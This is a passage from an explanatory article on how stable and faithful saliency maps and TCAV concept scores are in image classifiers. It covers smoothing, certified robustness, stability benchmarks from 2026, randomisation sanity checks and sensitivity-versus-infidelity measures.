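A large β nearly reproduces the original ReLU, while a small β makes its bend gentler. They prove that the curvature λ is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so a smaller β lowers the limit on how fast the map can change. For a single neuron, they show that this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a suitable noise distribution. They give no such proof for deeper networks, but the two kinds of map looked similar there.

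In their tests, lowering β largely recovered the original map from a manipulated picture. Maps also stayed much harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 of each. However, the map describes the softplus network, while the ReLU network still makes the predictions.

#### A guaranteed overlap

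A saliency method that withstands the known attacks may still fail against a better one, so Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, looked for a guarantee that covers every possible change up to a given size. Their method also averages over noisy copies, but it first sets the top entries of each noisy map (the top 10%, for example) to one and the rest to zero. The average for a pixel is then the share of noisy copies in which it was in the top group.

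Let m be that share for one pixel, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and ρ the largest total length of the change to the picture. No change within that limit can lift a second pixel above the first if the second pixel's share is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − 2ρ/σ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With ρ at a tenth of σ, a pixel with a share of 0.90 is safe from every pixel whose share is 0.86 or less.

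This gives a guarantee about overlap, for example that at least 700 of the top 1,000 pixels stay in the top 1,000. If fewer than 700 stayed, at least 301 new pixels would have entered, and one of them must have started at rank 1,301 or lower. That pixel would have overtaken one from the original top 700. So if the pixel at rank 1,300 cannot overtake the one at rank 700, at least 700 pixels stay.

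Ordinary SmoothGrad gets no useful guarantee this way. With the recommended 50 noisy copies, each average is so uncertain that the guarantee would require one pixel to score at least 0.79 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the uncertainty is manageable, but the guarantee is still unsatisfactory. The simplified maps do get a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet pictures.

However, the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Levine and colleagues report it for changes with a total length (ρ) of up to 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments changed pixel values by 8 out of 255. Applied to every pixel value, that change has a total length of about 12, roughly 400 times as long. Against actual attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, a slightly relaxed version of the method did significantly better than SmoothGrad but no better than an older variant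 that averages squared gradients.

#### Clearer maps are not always steadier

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to cause mistakes, was already the standard way to protect a network's answers. Levine and colleagues tested whether it also protects saliency maps, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They compared the top quarter of pixels in each map before and after an attack on the map. The overlap was 58.5% for the adversarially trained network and 57.3% for an ordinary one, where chance would give 25%. The training hardly helped, probably because it corrects wrong answers, and an attack on the map doesn't change the answer. A different training procedure, designed to keep the maps stable, raised the overlap above 80%.

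Yet the adversarially trained network produced clear, high-quality maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why robust networks tend to do so. Take a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of w · x. The shortest change that flips its answer has length

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the picture and the gradient w. For pictures of equal length, a robust classifier is therefore one whose gradient resembles the picture, and people find such a map easier to read.

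Real networks follow this only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different degrees of robustness by penalising large gradients. The typical resemblance between map and picture rose with robustness, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. For individual ImageNet pictures, resemblance and robustness had no visible relation. They attribute this to the networks being far from linear.

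The two results are compatible, because resemblance to the picture and stability under attack are different properties. A person can't tell from a clear map how easily a small input change would alter it.

### Stability tests from 2026

Most of the older experiments used convolutional networks, which process a picture through small overlapping windows. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. These cut the picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch takes from the others. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks of both kinds, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they made three small random changes and recorded the largest change in the map. Some of their averages, where lower is more stable, are:

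| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Grad-CAM weights the features of a late layer by their gradients. It is among the steadiest methods on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but among the least steady on the other two networks, so a stability result for one network can't be assumed to hold for another. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and averages the effect on the output. It uses no gradients and is fairly steady on all the networks. SmoothGrad beats the simple gradient on all eight networks, which suggests that averaging still works.

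Attention rollout, which traces the attention weights back through the layers, was even steadier, at 0.09. It applied only to ViT-B/16, and its maps were barely better than a random point at locating the object.

These figures are rough because a few extreme pictures distort some of the averages, including the average of 73 for another method on Swin-B. The networks also differ in size, so design may not explain all the differences between them. Three random changes per picture will rarely include a change close to the worst case.

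There is no settled way to measure stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes three relative measures, which divide the change in the saliency map by the change in the input, the network's internal representation, or its logits, respectively. The last two account for cases where a small change to the image greatly changes the representation or logits, so a different map is expected.

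The choice can reverse a ranking. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured both the absolute change in the map and the change relative to the map's own size and the change in the input, again with random changes:

| Method | ResNet101, absolute | ResNet101, relative | ViT-Base, absolute | ViT-Base, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
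| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 30 | 0.47 | 21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.18 | 12 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Their method, ERIG | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

On ResNet101, SmoothGrad is five times as stable as integrated gradients by the absolute measure but less than a third as stable by the relative one. This is probably because SmoothGrad's maps contain smaller numbers, which makes absolute changes smaller too.

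The same caution applies to ERIG. It follows the path of integrated gradients from a black picture, but it divides each change in the output among the pixels with weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the slope for pixel i, and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much instability these weights can add, and part of that limit shrinks as τ grows. They usually set τ to 3.

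With so many pixels, each weight is tiny, which helps explain why ERIG's absolute change is 31 to 200 times smaller than that of the next-best method. Its advantage on the relative measure is between 1.4 and 13 times, and even this may be an overstatement, because two nearly uniform maps differ little relative to their size. Making the weights more equal doesn't change the order of the pixels at any one step of the path, so measuring the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, would be a useful further test. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG does about as well as the best existing methods when they add or remove pixels in order of importance, and that its stability advantage also holds for chosen changes.

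Other researchers train the network to produce steadier maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) does this for two vision transformers and tests whether the map stays consistent when the picture is flipped left to right. The stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for the smaller transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger one, while accuracy fell slightly. A flip is easy to see, so this doesn't show that the maps would stay consistent under invisible changes.

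There is less evidence for language models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks the words in a sentence by how much attention they receive in DistilBERT, a small language model. The experiment used ten versions of the model, made by adding slight random noise to the attention weights. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. "Not" and "bad" swapped ranks 40% of the time. Training the model five times with different random seeds is a more realistic source of variation, and it left only 14.5% of the pairs unstable.

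Both experiments changed the model rather than the text, so they don't repeat Ghorbani and colleagues' test. Neighbouring tokens may also receive almost equal attention, in which case a tiny change could swap them. Similarly, a picture with S near zero can easily switch between counting and not counting towards a TCAV score. The paper calls the result preliminary.

### Thousands of pixel directions or one concept direction

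These results don't transfer directly to concept scores. An attacker who redraws a saliency map can adjust about 150,000 pixel values independently and search for the combination that changes the gradient's direction fastest. When an experimenter moves an input along a concept vector, the direction v is fixed and the only choice is the step size t.

The local concept score S also has less that can change than a saliency map, because the map shows every entry of the gradient and S keeps only the part along v. Suppose a layer has 100,000 numbers per activation, and the logit has a curvature of 1 along 100 perpendicular directions and 0 along the others. An attacker who can move the activation anywhere will find one of those 100 directions. Along a randomly chosen v, the average curvature is 100/100,000, or 0.001. The curvature along a concept vector could be much higher than along a random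 one, because a concept vector points where real activations vary and the network may well have learned to respond sharply there.

The attacks on saliency maps also keep the output constant, whereas a push along v normally changes it, except in pictures with S near zero. If S is 0.01 and the curvature is −0.02, S changes sign after a step of 0.5, when the logit has moved by only 0.0025. The picture's contribution to the TCAV score flips while the output stays almost the same, which is the closest a push along the concept's own direction comes to what Ghorbani and colleagues found.

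An attacker who can edit the pixels of the zebra pictures is no longer limited to the concept's direction, because changing the pixels changes both the activation and the gradient. But each picture counts only once toward the TCAV score, so the attacker has to flip the sign of S for many pictures to change the score by much.

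## Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

Critics of unstable explanations usually treat stability as a sign of correctness. Spelled out, their argument goes:

1. If two inputs look the same and get the same prediction, the network processes them in the same way.
2. A correct explanation describes how the network processes an input.
3. So the two inputs should get similar explanations, and if they don't, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

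The conclusion would follow if the claim about processing were true, but that claim is often false because a network can reach the same answer in different ways. The two-pixel network described earlier outputs the brighter pixel, and a change of 0.01 is enough to switch which pixel that is. To check how closely the prediction and the map are linked, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and computed the angle between the change that alters the prediction fastest and the change that alters the map fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a steady prediction seems to be little evidence that the gradient is steady too.

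They accept that both maps can be correct, but they still consider fragility a problem because of how people use maps. In their example, a clinician learns that one region of a tissue image led a network to classify it as malignant, and may take a biopsy there or look for similar features in other patients. Both uses assume that the reason also holds for very similar images. If an indistinguishable image yields a different region, the map was a poor guide for either purpose, even if it showed the slopes accurately.

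This is a good reply, but it changes the complaint from the explanation being false to it being narrower than the clinician assumed. Calculating the same slopes more accurately wouldn't help with that.

The original argument works better for concept scores that change with the random photographs behind the CAV. The processing is then exactly the same each time, so scores of 0.2 and 0.8 can't both be right about stripes. (New striped pictures are a less clear case, because a different set of stripes may define a slightly different concept.)

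### Two networks that do the same calculation

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed the similarly clean case for saliency maps mentioned briefly in the previous section. They trained a small network on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel value and changed the offsets in the first layer of a copy of the network to compensate:

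b₂ = b₁ − w · m

The constant added to every picture is m, here −1 for each pixel. Every neuron in the copy produces the same number as in the original, so only the encoding of the pictures differs.

The simple gradient gave identical maps for the two networks. So did guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps because the pixel values differ between the networks. For example, with a weight of 2, an offset of 0 and a pixel value of 0.5, the original network's output is 1. In the copy, the pixel value is −0.5 and the offset is 2, so the output is also 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input is 1 in the original and −1 in the copy.

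Shifting the input encoding changed the integrated gradients map when the reference picture was all zeros, but not when it was black. Kindermans and colleagues treat such changes as failures. One could also say that the two maps show different comparisons, since zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. A map relative to black and a map relative to white can both be correct. The problem is that the encoding, rather than a deliberate choice, determined the reference color.

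Choosing a black reference doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every picture instead of a uniform shade, the integrated gradients maps changed whichever reference they tried, and the pattern appeared in them. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it averages over noisy copies of the picture but keeps the underlying method's reference.

The local concept score S passes the corresponding test, because a constant added to every activation cancels out in the difference of means and leaves the gradient unchanged. Rescaling is a harder test. Suppose we double a layer's first activation and halve the next layer's weights on it, so that no output changes. Let the zebra gradient be (1, −0.5), and let the difference of means and the classifier's weights both be (1, 1). S is then 0.5 with either vector (ignoring the scaling to length one, which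 doesn't affect the sign). After the change, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5) and the difference of means is (2, 1), so S is still 0.5. But logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, fitted to overlapping groups, would halve its first weight. Its vector becomes (0.5, 1), and S becomes −0.25. The classifier's score can therefore change sign even though the network's behaviour stays the same, which is another reason to prefer the difference of means.

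### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map can also be stable because it depends little on the network. An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network, yet its output looks much like the maps from some saliency methods.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps change when they should. Been Kim, who introduced TCAV, co-wrote both this paper and the one on constant shifts. In the weight test, the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned was left. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. In another version they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. A map that looks the same after the weights are randomised can't help anyone debug the trained network.

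In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The simple gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation barely changed in the weight test, even when every weight was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by it. Combining these results with those for constant shifts gives:

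| Method | After a shift that the network cancels | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Same | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Barely changes |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | Changes | Outline stays, signs change |

Only the simple gradient gives the desired result in both columns, but it is also one of the easiest methods to attack with small changes to the image.

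The outline survives in the last two methods because they multiply the gradient by the image. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape shows up even when the gradient is random. An analyst judging the maps by eye could easily mistake them for real explanations. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only when Adebayo and colleagues distinguished positive from negative importance.

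They also explain how a gradient map can show edges even when the network has learned nothing. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are on. Across a uniform area the same neurons are on, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of neurons is different, so the edge stands out. They suspect something similar happens in deeper networks.

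### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Later researchers have questioned how much these tests prove. One objection is that the results depend on whether the maps keep their signs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the maps before and after. For the simple gradient, the correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without. For integrated gradients, it was 0.18 and 0.61. Discarding the signs therefore makes both methods look fairly independent of the weights, although they look mostly dependent on them when the signs are kept.

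Another objection is that the outcome depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the simple gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Ordinary photographs often have one prominent object and little else to highlight, so trained and untrained networks may produce similar maps.

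Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise the most serious objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, where they show that pure noise gets almost perfect results in the weight test. The usual similarity measure depends on how the two maps vary together, and independent noise maps don't vary together. A method can therefore do better in the test just by being noisier, and gradients in ReLU networks are noisy.

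They also argue that a correct map should survive partial randomisation to some extent. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random. When they randomised everything after the twelfth layer of a VGG16, a lake surface and an area of grass remained unimportant, and the outline of a fish remained important. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer, so randomising one layer left many of the logits similar, and the explanation should then stay similar too.

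They also compared the weight test with a faithfulness test that blurs parts of the picture and checks whether the output changes most where the map predicts. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the simple gradient and integrated gradients on the faithfulness test, but worse than both on the weight test.

This is a strong case against using the weight test to rank methods. It is a weaker case against the original result for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when the early layers were also random. The good result with blurring may have a simpler explanation. Networks usually depend on objects, and objects have edges, so a map of the edges could predict the effect of blurring without describing this particular network. Running an edge detector through the same blurring test would show how much of the result edges explain, but Binder and colleagues don't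 report this comparison in their main results.

Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This inference is too strong, because a noise map would also have low similarity. Passing the test can show at most that a map depends on the weights.

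### A concept score that never varies

The most stable score in Martin's thesis is the one for "striped" and zebras at mixed10. It was 1.00 with all six ways of estimating the vector, with a standard deviation of 0.000 over 25 runs each time. Yet it did not change under two substitutions similar to the randomisation tests: replacing the zebra photographs with noise images, as mentioned earlier, and replacing the striped examples with dotted ones. Over repeated runs, "dotted" averaged between 0.87 and 0.99 at mixed10, depending on the method, but only 0.01 to 0.21 one block earlier, at mixed9.

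Most of this follows from how little of the network is left after mixed10. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a linear model has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. The logits are linear in the mixed10 activations, so the slope of the zebra logit along v is the same for a picture of a zebra as for noise. Martin used probabilities, which could let the sign of S differ between pictures, but his results for random CAVs suggest that it rarely did. Their scores for zebras averaged 0.61, and the large standard deviation reported earlier implies that nearly all were close to 0 or 1, so a random CAV scored about 1 roughly six times in ten.

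Moving along the striped vector raises the zebra output whatever the picture shows, so the result for noise images isn't really an error. But the score then contains almost no information about zebra pictures, because it amounts to one comparison repeated 150 times.

The result for dots is more troubling, because few people would expect dots to count in favour of "zebra". Dotted and striped examples both show a texture that fills the picture, while the negative examples are ordinary photographs. Both vectors may therefore point partly towards textures in general. If so, S is correct for the "dotted" vector but misleading about dots. Training a CAV on striped against dotted pictures would remove most of what they share, but Martin didn't try this.

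His remedy was to count only pictures with S above a threshold, chosen to keep random CAVs below a score of about 0.1. A score of 0.3 would then be meaningful, whereas an ordinary TCAV score of 0.3 is probably not significant. To set the threshold automatically, he collected 3,000 values of S from 20 random CAVs and 150 zebra pictures. At mixed10, any one vector gives largely the same result across pictures, so these values are closer to 20 independent observations than to 3,000, and the threshold is less precise than it looks.

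The new score still counts only positive slopes, so a concept that strongly lowers the output gets 0, just like an irrelevant one. It also doesn't reveal whether a vector has the wrong name. A vector labeled "dotted" that actually follows the shared texture direction will pass if the slope along that direction is large enough.

### Measuring stability and faithfulness separately

Yeh and colleagues give each property its own measure, and lower is better for both. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a distance r of the picture:

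sensitivity = max ‖map(y) − map(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the map to predict how the output h responds to a change δ:

infidelity = average of [δ · map(x) − (h(x) − h(x − δ))]²

A map that is the same for every picture has a sensitivity of zero, so Yeh and colleagues reject low sensitivity as a goal in itself. Infidelity depends on which changes to the picture the analyst averages over. The simple gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single pixels, but other maps do better for larger changes, such as removing random squares from the picture.

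The two-pixel network makes the difference concrete. The table compares three maps for the picture (0.51, 0.50): the gradient (1, 0), the SmoothGrad map (0.53, 0.47) and a blank map (0, 0). The errors are the square roots of infidelity when one pixel at a time moves up or down by the given amount:

| Map | Change in the map at (0.50, 0.51) | Error for changes of 0.005 | Error for changes of 0.2 |
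|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 1.41 | 0 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Blank | 0 | 0.004 | 0.138 |

The blank map is the most stable explanation and the least faithful. The gradient is exact for small changes but hardly better than the blank map for large ones, because a change of 0.2 can make the other pixel the brighter one.

On real pictures the two properties come apart as well. These are results for ImageNet, where Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradient-based maps by the picture's difference from a baseline and used the removal of squares to measure infidelity:

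| Map | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Map optimised for removing squares | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The most faithful map is the least stable. Its faithfulness score had an advantage, because the researchers optimised the map for the same changes they used to test it. Guided backpropagation has lower infidelity than the gradient even though it barely depends on the weights, so low infidelity doesn't guarantee that a map depends much on what the network learned.

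They also tested whether people can use the maps. Sixteen people saw pictures of a bird or a frog with a caption beside it, and used a map to judge whether the network relied on the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with a map optimised for removing one half of the image, compared with 47% for the gradient, 50% for SmoothGrad and 53% for integrated gradients. The optimised map had the right answer built in, because it was optimised for what the question asked about. SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient comes to one more correct answer out of 32.

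### What smoothing costs

One might expect smoothing to buy stability at the expense of faithfulness. In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, modest smoothing usually improved both, with a few ties. For plain gradients on MNIST, SmoothGrad cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also prove a limit:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps nearby

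C₁ is small when the network's response to a change varies much less between neighbouring pictures than the maps' predictions of that response do. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of neighbouring maps have opposite signs and cancel. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, smoothing is sure to help when C₂ is below 0.6. The limit is useful only when C₁ is below 0.25, because the factor is otherwise undefined or negative.

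A drawback of smoothing is that the map describes a neighbourhood instead of a point. In the two-pixel example, it attributes 0.47 of the effect to a pixel that has no effect at that picture. This may suit a clinician who wants a reason that holds for similar images, but an engineer investigating why one altered picture fooled a network may need the slopes at that picture. Smoothing would mix those slopes with slopes from pictures that the network handles differently.

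The same choice arises along a concept vector. In the earlier example, the image's zebra logit has a slope of 0.4 that falls by 0.2 with each unit of push. For a step of 0.5, the local score predicts a rise of 0.2, close to the actual 0.175. For a step of 4, it predicts a rise of 1.6, but the logit ends where it started. Averaging S over those four units gives zero, which is correct for the long step but would also predict no change for the short one.
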